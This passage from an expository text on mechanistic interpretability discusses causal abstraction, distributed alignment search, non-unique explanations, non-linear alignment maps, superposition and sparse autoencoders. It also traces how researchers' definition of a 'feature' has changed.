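Separate groups of neurons are often too strict a requirement, because a network may spread one variable over many neurons that also carry others. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations h as the same number of new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back:

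h′ = φ⁻¹(chosen coordinates of φ(h_source), other coordinates of φ(h_base))

In distributed alignment search, a researcher picks the algorithm and the number of coordinates, then trains φ so that the network's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues, who introduced the method, restricted φ to rotations, so each new coordinate is a direction.

### Adding three numbers

Geiger and colleagues (2021) explain the test with a network that adds three numbers a, b and c, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b and then adds c. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If a group of neurons L carries S, then inserting L's activations from the source run into the base run should make the network output 9 + 3 = 12.

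An output of 12 fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because a group that carried b + c would also give 12. Each number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two adds 6. A different source, such as (4, 7, 9), would give different outputs for the two groups.

| What L contributes | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
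| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| nothing | 6 | 6 |

For this reason, the definition requires agreement for every pair of inputs. A thousand possible inputs give a million pairs, and the researcher has to run a similar test for the neurons that are supposed to carry c.

Wrong outputs are informative too. If the output stays at 6 for every source, it does not depend on L, even if a probe can read a + b off L's activations. Geiger and colleagues show that this can happen by constructing a small network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role. An output of 15 suggests that the network has already added c. Either failure is first evidence that S is not at L. It becomes evidence against the algorithm only after the researcher has tried the other places where S might be.

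Even a perfect score does not show that the network has added a and b by the time it reaches L. Suppose the neurons in L merely copy a and b, and the network adds all three numbers at the end. The swap then brings in 4 and 5, and the output is still 12. The definition permits this because the alignment can translate the pair (4, 5) as 9. The researcher has established only that a + b is all that L contributes to the output. To check whether the addition has happened, she could look for a part of L that carries a alone. If swapping that part gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, the two numbers are still separate in L.

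### Partial matches

Geiger and colleagues then applied the method to a real task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined quantifiers and negations, as in "every baker eats no bread". BERT, an early transformer, got 88% of the test examples right, while a recurrent network got 46%. Geiger and colleagues suspected that BERT did better because it compared the sentences phrase by phrase, in the same order as a logical algorithm that solves the task. Interchange interventions showed that BERT partly followed this algorithm and the recurrent network did not.

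The exact definition of causal abstraction doesn't allow for degrees, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes work on large networks as aiming at approximate causal abstraction. According to Geiger and colleagues' later paper, measuring how good an approximation is requires choosing a measure of distance between outcomes, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic such as the average. Beckers, Halpern and a co-author had instead used the largest distance, which is a worst-case standard. An algorithm that goes wrong on one pair in a hundred has an IIA of 99%, but it may be a poor description by the worst-case standard. The theory allows both standards, but the worst-case one is better suited to looking for rare failures.

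Interchange interventions test whether changing a variable changes the output as predicted. In causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, a researcher instead replaces activations in ways that should make no difference if her hypothesis is true, and checks that the network still performs as well. If her hypothesis is that L carries only a + b, she can take L's activations from any input in which a + b is also 3, such as (0, 3, 8), and the base input should still give 6. Causal scrubbing catches hypotheses that leave out something the network uses, but it is less good at catching those with superfluous detail. If she claims that L carries a and b separately, she will take its activations only from inputs with the same a and b, and the output will stay at 6 even if L carries only their sum. Geiger and colleagues show how to describe causal scrubbing, path patching and several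 other methods in terms of causal abstraction.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether an algorithm with a perfect score must be the only one, using networks small enough for a nearly exhaustive search. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can build XOR from simpler functions in several ways, for example as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", so it makes sense to ask which way the network does it.

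Researchers usually do this in one of two orders, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. Some first look for a circuit that does the task by itself, then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each had on average 535.8 interpretations (45,543 in all) in which every neuron behaved consistently as some logical function. Other researchers start with an algorithm and use interchange interventions to look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms this way. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 perfect alignments, not counting those that were narrower versions of others.

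As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These totals probably overstate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but both can be right if the network copies a value from one layer to the next. XOR is also an easy test to pass because, apart from added noise, it has only four inputs, which make 16 pairs of base and source, and its output is always 0 or 1. In the adding example, one badly chosen pair could not separate three hypotheses, and in a task with so few pairs, even testing all of them may not separate the competing explanations. Consistent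 with this, the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, though it stopped falling after four functions.

Two different algorithms with perfect scores are harder to explain away. The problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers contain any valid circuit.

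Williams and colleagues deny that a network has one true decomposition, and they cite causal abstraction as a way to relate descriptions at different levels. Their pluralism concerns explanations that differ in level or purpose, so it does not resolve the disagreement found by Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately held both fixed and still got conflicting explanations of how the same network computes the same function.

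Whether it matters that an explanation is not unique depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues concede that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. They illustrate this with a dispute about distributed alignment search. Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can activate a dormant pathway, one that the network does not normally use, and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the network. This is a good defence of the method as a means of control, but it leaves much of the criticism unanswered if the aim is to find out how the network normally works.

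In these experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out. For those who do want a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest going back to the theory. They point out that IIA doesn't fully implement causal abstraction, which requires an account of all the network's states and a causal reason for leaving any part out. Some of the extra explanations may have passed because IIA is less strict than the definition of causal abstraction.

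### Maps that do the work themselves

The definition itself turned out to be too weak in another respect. It requires an alignment map but does not restrict what kind of function the map may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible function will do, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

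- One could in principle list the possible inputs, as one can with texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network does the task correctly.

The adding network shows why. Since every input produces different activations in a layer, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them, look up a + b and write the result in a separate coordinate. After the swap, this coordinate holds 9 while the others still identify the input as (1, 2, 3). No input produces that combination, so whoever defines the map can choose to convert it into activations that make the network output 12. The same method works for b + c, or for an algorithm nobody would think of. The map does the calculation,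 and the rest of the network only turns the activations it receives into an output.

The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: the identity, which leaves neurons as they are; linear maps, which amount to rotations; and non-linear maps made from reversible neural networks. In one task, a small network received four lists of numbers and had to say whether "are the first two equal?" and "are the last two equal?" had the same answer.

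With linear maps, an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately matched the early layers much better than the third. With non-linear maps it matched every layer almost perfectly, which removed the apparent evidence that the network works out the equalities early on. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights. Although the theorem applies to any algorithm, one that copies the first list and does everything else in a single step stayed at around 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear maps were too small for it.

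They also used the Mary and John task, with the Pythia family of language models. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before the model was trained. Smaller models that never learned the task could also be matched to the algorithm, though less well after training than before, so by this measure a network can implement an algorithm for a task it cannot do.

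With linear maps, by contrast, IIA rose roughly as the model got better at the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. This seems to be a good reason to trust linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues are inclined to agree, but they say they cannot give an argument for this intuition. IIA with linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so these maps too may have learned some of the task. There is also growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a researcher who permits only linear maps could miss. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Nobody has a principled way to choose between simple maps, which may miss structure that the network has, and complex maps, which can find structure that it lacks.

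The most promising response to the dilemma is to test the maps on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its IIA was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names, not how the model tracks word order. Such a test would expose many of the maps that the theorem permits. It doesn't remove the dilemma, because a researcher still has to decide how different the new cases should be, and in the other experiments the maps did work on inputs that were not in their training data.

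Researchers had the same argument earlier about probes, which can also learn a task themselves if they are complex enough. The proposed remedies included controls for memorisation and penalties for complexity, but Sutter and colleagues say the argument was never resolved. Without limits on the map, causal abstraction has much the same defect that Kitcher and Salmon found even earlier in van Fraassen's relevance relation.

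### Matching the claim to the evidence

One response is to keep the experiments but claim less from them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using Pearl's "ladder" of three kinds of causal question. Take a language model that refuses dangerous requests. An associational study might find that some activations predict refusal, which doesn't show that they cause it. An interventional study might change the activations and find that the model refuses more often. This shows that the change has an effect on prompts like those tested, but not that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, for example that the model would have refused a prompt it answered if the activations had been different.

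Joshi and colleagues also ask which hypotheses the evidence cannot distinguish. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same, so that only someone with a magnet can find the difference. Likewise, an experiment with the source input (4, 5, 6) cannot show whether a network has added a and b or b and c, so the right conclusion is that it could be either.

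They make the same point about activation patching. If patching one part changes the output, that part is sufficient to change it, but other parts may be too. Patching either of the two neurons in Marta's case can get her the loan, so neither experiment shows that the patched neuron is the cause of her rejection.

Joshi and colleagues examined how common such overstatement is by comparing 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the kind of evidence behind them. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. This result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which they treated as potentially making a counterfactual claim, though many researchers may mean only that a probe can recover the information. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this, and attribute the mismatch more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

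In one respect, the ladder suits medicine better than neural networks. Claims about what would have happened to a patient are hard to check because nobody can both give her a drug and withhold it. A researcher can run a network on the same prompt with and without a change and compare the results. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues cites this as an advantage of networks, which it calls "completely closed and controlled systems". Joshi and colleagues reply in effect that researchers must still specify what to hold fixed, and that the result for one prompt may not carry over to others. Both difficulties are real, but in the experiments of Méloux and Sutter it was harder to tell which algorithm or variable an intervention had tested.

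Causal abstraction took its method from the philosophy of causation. Its test is based on Woodward's and Pearl's idea of an intervention, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* used the same condition as a target for training networks. Philosophers discuss how to choose variables, but they did not specify which maps the test should permit. The restriction to linear maps came from a hypothesis about how networks store information. Because the definition of causal abstraction was exact, Sutter and colleagues could prove that it was too permissive. No one could prove that about the loose claim that a head "detects" a name. The framework does not seem to have ruled out anything that later worked, although researchers who insist on linear maps may yet find that they have done so.

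## How the working definition of a feature developed

The linear maps that Sutter and colleagues trusted but could not justify rest on a hypothesis about how networks store features. This hypothesis is hard to state exactly because researchers have changed what they mean by "feature" several times since 2020, and have often used the word in two senses at once.

### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" can refer to something inside a network, such as a neuron or a direction, or to a property of the input, such as a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues describe Williams's 2024 argument that this usage confuses the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that represents something, with its content, which is what that state represents. Vehicles act on other vehicles and eventually produce the output, whereas the content is an external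 condition that matters for the task.

In the bank's loan network, the first neuron is a vehicle, and its content (if it has one) is that an applicant's debts exceed half her income. Someone who calls burden a feature could mean the vehicle or the content. This ambiguity is often harmless, but the two senses lead to different research questions. A researcher interested in contents might ask whether a language model represents causes in the world or only which words go together. Another might ask whether the model's vehicles are single neurons or directions across many neurons.

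Finding a vehicle does not show what it represents. For example, the burden neuron's activation may vary with applicants' age as well as with their debts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any serious theory of representation must explain how a state can have one determinate content when it is causally or statistically related to many things.

### Neurons with one job and neurons with several

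Around 2020, the neuron was the usual candidate for the vehicle. Lee Sharkey's post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) traces two claims to *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Chris Olah and others: that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and that weights connect features into circuits. This picture suited many neurons in image classifiers. InceptionV1, for example, has neurons that respond to curves, and researchers have found similar neurons in other vision networks.

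*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect contents to line up with neurons. Language models turn each word into a list of numbers. If one rotated all these lists and undid the rotation in the next layer's weights, the model would compute the same thing, so no single position in the list is special. But many layers apply a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to each neuron separately. Rotating the activations of such a layer would change the results, so training somewhat favors giving each content its own neuron.

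InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, although researchers proposed a new interpretation of it in 2026. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, requests for web pages and Korean text. Neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

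Researchers could have accepted "cat or car" as the content of the cat-and-car neuron and kept neurons as vehicles. Instead, they kept "cat" and "car" as separate contents and looked for other vehicles. This seems reasonable, because the network classifies cats and cars differently and must therefore tell them apart somewhere. But it also required a judgment about which contents are natural, which the neuron's responses did not settle.

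### Three candidate definitions

Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature, all of which define contents rather than vehicles:

- any function of the input
- an interpretable property, meaning the presence in the input of a concept that people can understand
- a property that "a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing"

The definitions give different verdicts on some hard cases.

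| Content | Any function | Interpretable property | Own neuron in a large enough network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A curve | yes | yes | yes |
| "Cat or car" | yes | unclear | no, if large networks separate the two |
| A chemical structure no human has named | yes | no, until someone understands it | yes, if large networks reliably give it a neuron |
| The day of the week | yes | yes | unclear, since a neuron outputs only one number |

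Under the first definition, polysemantic neurons are no longer a problem, because whatever a neuron responds to is a function of the input and so counts as a feature. The definition is too permissive, for the same reason that causal abstraction is too permissive when there are no limits on the map. Elhage and colleagues object that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while their sum and difference seem to be mixtures of features.

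They argue against the second definition with the example of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. If it had discovered a chemical structure that helps it make these predictions, people might not understand the structure at first, but it would be odd to deny that it was a feature. What counts as a feature under this definition also depends on what the observer knows. Suppose a neuron in a medical network responds more strongly to heavier patients and to shorter ones. A researcher who has never heard of body mass index might call it polysemantic, while a doctor would see a single property.

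The third definition handles both cases, and Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with it in mind. They concede that it is slightly circular. To check whether a large network has given a property its own neuron, a researcher must already be able to tell one property from a mixture of several. The definition is also hard to refute, since anyone who finds a mixed neuron can say the network was too small.

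Elhage and colleagues did not commit to this definition either, and thought it important not to "prematurely attach to a definition". In a footnote, they support leaving the concept open by citing a book by the philosopher Imre Lakatos on how often researchers need to rethink their definitions.

### Three contents in two dimensions

Their proposal about vehicles was more definite. In a linear representation, each content i has a direction Wᵢ, and a layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its content is present. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if there were one direction for gender and another for royalty.

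One might expect a layer with two neurons to have room for only two contents. The superposition hypothesis says that networks store more contents than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. In the smallest example, three directions of length 1 lie at 120 degrees to each other in a plane:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A content can be read out by multiplying the activations by its direction, number by number, and adding up the results. A direction multiplied by itself in this way gives 1, and multiplied by either of the others gives −0.5.

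| Contents present | Activations | Readout | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one content is present, the overlap produces two false readings of −0.5, which ReLU removes. When two are present, the network's output shows the right pair, but each at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and the output is the same as for an empty input. Both neurons are polysemantic. For example, content 1 raises the first neuron's activation, and the other two lower it.

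The triangle therefore helps only if contents are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. The alternative is to give two contents a neuron each and always read the third as zero. If each content is independently present in half of all inputs, the average squared error is 0.56 for the triangle and 0.50 for the alternative. If each is present in 10% of inputs, the errors are 0.017 and 0.10, and at 1% they are 0.00015 and 0.01. Most things that a language model might need to represent, such as a particular famous person, are absent from nearly every text.

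Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They invented data with five contents of unequal importance and trained a small network to compress them into two numbers and then restore them. When the contents were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU kept only the most important ones, however sparse the data. Layers with more dimensions have far more room, because the number of directions nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

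These networks were tiny, and the researchers had chosen the features themselves. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and notes that the existence of polysemantic neurons does not show that superposition causes them.

Bricken and colleagues found another possible cause of polysemanticity when they tried to prevent superposition by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. The neurons remained polysemantic. They explain this with a network that has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't, and four equally common contents A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three words. Its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3,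 or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. This also counts somewhat against the third definition, which relies on training to separate contents once a network has enough neurons.

### Dictionary entries

If contents have overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions without knowing the contents beforehand. The method they settled on was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

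x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of entry i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that entry is active, and b is a constant. An encoder calculates the strengths with one layer of weights and a ReLU, so they are never negative. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise

‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises total activity, and λ sets the balance between them.

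The triangle shows why the second term is necessary. An SAE with the three directions as its dictionary could reproduce the activations (1, 0) with strengths (1, 0, 0) or equally well with (2, 1, 1), since equal amounts of all three directions cancel. The penalty is 1 for the first description and 4 for the second, so training favors the first, which has a single active entry. This is the right answer if the contents really are sparse, which is an assumption of the method that training doesn't test.

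Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 entries, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail. They chose a weak method because a more powerful one might recover information that the transformer could not use. Sutter's non-linear maps later had a similar problem. They also trained the SAEs without using each entry's effect on the transformer's output, so that effect could serve as an independent check on that entry's content.

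The meaning of "feature" changed between 2022 and 2023. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues used the word for properties of the input that directions in activation space represent. A year later, Bricken and colleagues, who included several of the same people, used it for the directions themselves: "We call these directions features". They took no position on whether models are composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description, though finding similar features in different models suggested to them that features exist in some sense beyond a single model.

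Researchers soon applied the method to much larger models. In May 2024, the AI company Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million entries on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) puts the number of interpretable features found at about twelve million. One entry responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. When researchers increased its strength, the model brought up the bridge unprompted. A few weeks later, as Simon Willison reported on his blog, OpenAI announced 16 million features in GPT-4, which it described as "patterns of activity that we hope are human interpretable". By then, researchers in practice called whatever an SAE found a feature and hoped it would be interpretable.

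This is in effect an operational definition, and what counts as a feature under it depends on the size of the dictionary the researcher chooses. A small dictionary may have one entry for dogs, while a larger one has separate entries for poodles and golden retrievers, and a still larger one has an entry for wet golden retrievers. The method does not determine which size is correct. Williams and colleagues argue that this "feature splitting" is an anomaly only if one assumes that a network has one true decomposition. That may be right for dogs and poodles, which are both legitimate contents, but it is less helpful for determining how many vehicles the network has.

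### The circle of weekdays

SAEs are built on the assumption that every vehicle is a single direction. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found vehicles in language models that did not fit this assumption. According to elsiejang1, the activations for the days of the week lay in order on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. The months of the year and the years of the twentieth century also formed circles.

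Suppose a network represents the days of the week on a circle, which needs two dimensions, with Monday at 0 degrees and each later day a seventh of a turn further on. The network could then work out "three days after Monday" by turning three sevenths of the way round. Along a single direction through Monday, Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62, so they can't be distinguished by that direction alone. Seven dictionary entries, each with its own direction, would distinguish the days but would not show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. It is more natural to treat the whole plane as the vehicle and the day of the week as its content.

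Elhage and colleagues had discussed multi-dimensional features in an appendix in 2022, so the idea was familiar to people who thought of features as directions. The practical difficulty, as Sharkey notes, is that there is no general way to identify such features or to say where one ends and the next begins. Any two directions span a plane, and most planes presumably represent nothing of interest.

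Joshi and colleagues accept this consequence. They define a feature as any subspace of a layer's activations (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent), possibly after a change of coordinates. Determining whether a given feature means anything requires further evidence. The definition is exact, but almost as permissive as "any function of the input". This does less harm here because the definition concerns only vehicles and makes no claim about content.

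### Sharkey's two waves

Sharkey explains these changes with a model from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Researchers in a mature field share a paradigm, a set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. They solve puzzles with it until unsolved anomalies accumulate and cause a crisis, which ends when they agree on a new paradigm. Sharkey applies the model on a smaller scale, to what he calls waves within interpretability.

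The first wave lasted from about 2012 to 2021. Many people then doubted that neural networks had any intelligible structure, and researchers set out to find some. Polysemantic neurons led to a crisis in this wave. The second wave began in 2022 with "Toy Models of Superposition", and SAEs were its main method. In Sharkey's view, it entered a crisis in 2025, set off by disappointing tests of SAEs. His list of its anomalies begins with the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature, which he believes causes many of the field's other conceptual problems. The list also includes feature splitting, multi-dimensional features, and the theory's failure to explain why features have the geometry they do.

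Sharkey proposes taking mechanisms as the basic unit instead. In parameter decomposition, researchers split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should have one function, so that removing it makes no difference on inputs that don't need that function. He can then define features as "properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms". A feature is again a property of the input, as in the third definition from 2022, but this definition refers to parts of the actual network instead of neurons in an imaginary larger one.

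In the comments on Sharkey's post, Adam Shai rewrote this passage with "activation" in place of "parameter" and argued that it worked just as well, because one could also define mechanisms as circuits of activations. Sharkey replied that he had not claimed to have a new paradigm and that his method naturally resembles the one it is meant to repair. Shai seems right about the definition, since any precise account of mechanisms would yield a precise account of features. The hard part is showing that the mechanisms are the right ones, and Sharkey says the methods were not yet robust or scalable enough to do this. He has continued the work with Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

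Some who apply Kuhn to the field see no established paradigms in it. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024) suggests that researchers may not have good enough concepts to understand what they are looking at. Sharkey would probably agree with much of this, since he also thinks the inherited paradigm is poor, and he calls his own account vague and subjective. As Sharkey presents Kuhn's model, researchers turn to philosophy during a crisis, after anomalies have appeared. If that is how fields develop, a debate about the meaning of "feature" was more likely to be useful in 2025 than in 2012.

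### A strict definition in 2020

If researchers had agreed in 2020 that a feature is a property with its own neuron, they would have excluded the directions in word vectors, everything stored in superposition, and the Golden Gate Bridge entry. Language models would have seemed to have hardly any features, and researchers might have concluded, much as Grimsley and colleagues did, that these models could not be explained by their parts.

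Researchers already had reasons not to equate features with individual neurons. The word-vector results were well known, and neuroscientists had been describing neurons with "mixed selectivity", their term for polysemanticity, since perhaps 1998. Someone familiar with this work might have defined features as directions from the start. That would have saved time in 2020 but excluded the circular representation of weekdays reported in 2024. A strict definition based on neurons might also have been useful because its failures would have been easy to identify. Researchers could have counted the properties a network distinguishes without having a neuron for them.

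The loose concept of a feature made it hard to tell whether an SAE was working, and Bricken and colleagues found no measure of this that satisfied them. It also made feature counts hard to interpret. The millions of features in Claude and GPT-4 are dictionary entries, and whoever trains the SAE sets the maximum number. "On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition" says that large models appear to use at least hundreds of millions of features, but nobody can check such an estimate without a rule for when two entries have the same content. Still, Sharkey says in the comments on his post that knowing more neuroscience might have saved the field some time, but not a huge amount.

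Philosophers had discussed what the vehicles of representation in neural networks are since at least 1993, and Williams and colleagues say that this work anticipated the debate about linear representations. The philosophical work seems to have had little effect on interpretability methods. Elhage and colleagues name neuroscience and the mathematics of compressed sensing among the closest relatives of their ideas, and researchers changed the definition of a feature after finding neurons that respond to both cats and cars, and weekdays represented in a circle. The distinction between vehicle and content did expose an ambiguity, but only after sparse autoencoders were in wide use. Elhage and colleagues had refused to fix a definition, so researchers could treat a two-dimensional plane as a feature without first having to overturn one.

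## Whether experiments have settled what a feature is

It makes sense to leave the definition of a feature open if experiments can later provide one. For a while, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to provide one, because researchers could train a dictionary on a model's activations and call its entries the model's features. But if a network has a definite list of features, different dictionaries trained on it should mostly agree.

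### Dictionaries that disagree

Feature splitting was an early sign that experiments don't settle what a feature is. Bricken and colleagues had a dictionary of 512 entries in which one entry responded to Base64, a code that writes any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In their dictionary of 4,096 entries, three did. One responded to letters in these strings, another to digits, and another to strings that decode to ordinary text. The researchers learned from the larger dictionary that the model made these distinctions, but they still had no rule for when to stop enlarging it.

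The SAE's sparsity penalty explains part of the problem. Suppose a layer represents pictures that have one of two colours and one of two shapes. It has a direction of length 1 for each of the four properties, all at right angles, and it represents a blue square as the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions. An SAE with a dictionary of four entries could learn these four directions. Each picture would then activate two entries at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. The SAE could also learn one entry for each combination, such as "blue square". Each picture would then activate one entry at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the combinations, even though the layer represents colour and shape separately. With ten colours and ten shapes, the properties need 20 entries and the combinations need 100, so the size of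 the dictionary affects which of them an SAE can learn.

Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found signs that real SAE dictionaries do not provide canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that have no smaller parts. To test for completeness, they moved entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so it had been missing information, while others could only replace entries it already had. To test for smaller parts, they trained a second SAE on the directions in a large SAE's dictionary. Some entries could be divided further, such as one for Einstein, which broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

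Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which determines the weights before training. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with 131,000 entries shared only 30% of their entries. SAEs trained with the penalty described above had more entries in common than those of a newer type, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest entries. The overlap between the features two researchers find in a model therefore depends partly on how they train their SAEs.

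In another control, similar to the one Adebayo and colleagues used on saliency maps, researchers trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. On common automatic measures, including how well a language model can describe what activates an entry, these SAEs often scored about as well as SAEs from trained transformers. One likely reason is that text itself has structure. Even a random network produces different activations for different words, so an SAE can find an entry for a single word, which is easy to describe. Some entries from trained models clearly reflect what the model has learned, but an average score can't be used to identify them. A clear description of an entry is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to detect what the description mentions.

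### Whether there is one right decomposition

One reading of these results is that a network has a true decomposition and SAEs have not found it. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* sets out an ambitious version of this view in order to question it. On that version, a large enough catalogue of features would describe a model completely, and the model's whole computation would consist of interactions between interpretable atoms. Someone who believes this can attribute the results to flaws in the SAEs, since disagreement between SAEs doesn't rule out a true decomposition any more than disagreement between thermometers rules out temperature. The example of colours and shapes supports this reading, because there the SAE misses the known answer.

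The other reading is the pluralism of Williams and colleagues, who hold that the best decomposition depends on the researcher's purpose. Pluralism can account for feature splitting, but the result about seeds raises the same difficulty for it as the experiments of Méloux and colleagues. Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries had the same size, training data and purpose. A pluralist can reply that many decompositions may be equally good for a single purpose, but this is a stronger claim than saying that different purposes require different decompositions.

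The best evidence for a true decomposition would be agreement between methods that rest on different assumptions. Chemists have this for the elements, because they get the same list whether they split compounds with electricity, weigh them or look at the light from hot gases. In a neural network, SAEs with different seeds and methods that split up the weights would have to find the same units, and intervening on those units would need to produce the predicted effects. The methods would also have to agree more about a trained network than about a random one, since otherwise they might only be finding structure in the text. The 30% overlap between SAEs with different seeds is far from this level of agreement.

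Neither view can be refuted as it stands, because a believer in the true decomposition can say that nobody has found it yet, and a pluralist can say that some other purpose would favour other units. Pluralists could make their view testable by first listing the purposes, such as predicting a model's answers to new questions and removing one of its abilities, and then claiming that no single decomposition will be best for all of them. If one turned out to be, that claim would be false, though pluralists could still hope that other purposes would favour different units.

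A researcher can use several methods without being a pluralist in this sense. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability tools company Goodfire, expects no single tool to win. He would use one method for the running total that a transformer passes from layer to layer and another for attention, and he thinks the layers of neurons in between are fairly tractable already. His view is compatible with a true decomposition whose units differ from one part of the network to the next.

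### The V-shaped neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Balsam's colleague Nick Cammarata proposed the neurons themselves as the right units. He thinks the field turned to SAEs because it misread its early evidence. Two people who open the same network find the same neurons, whatever their random seeds. That makes neurons convenient, but it doesn't show that they are the units in which the network is easiest to understand.

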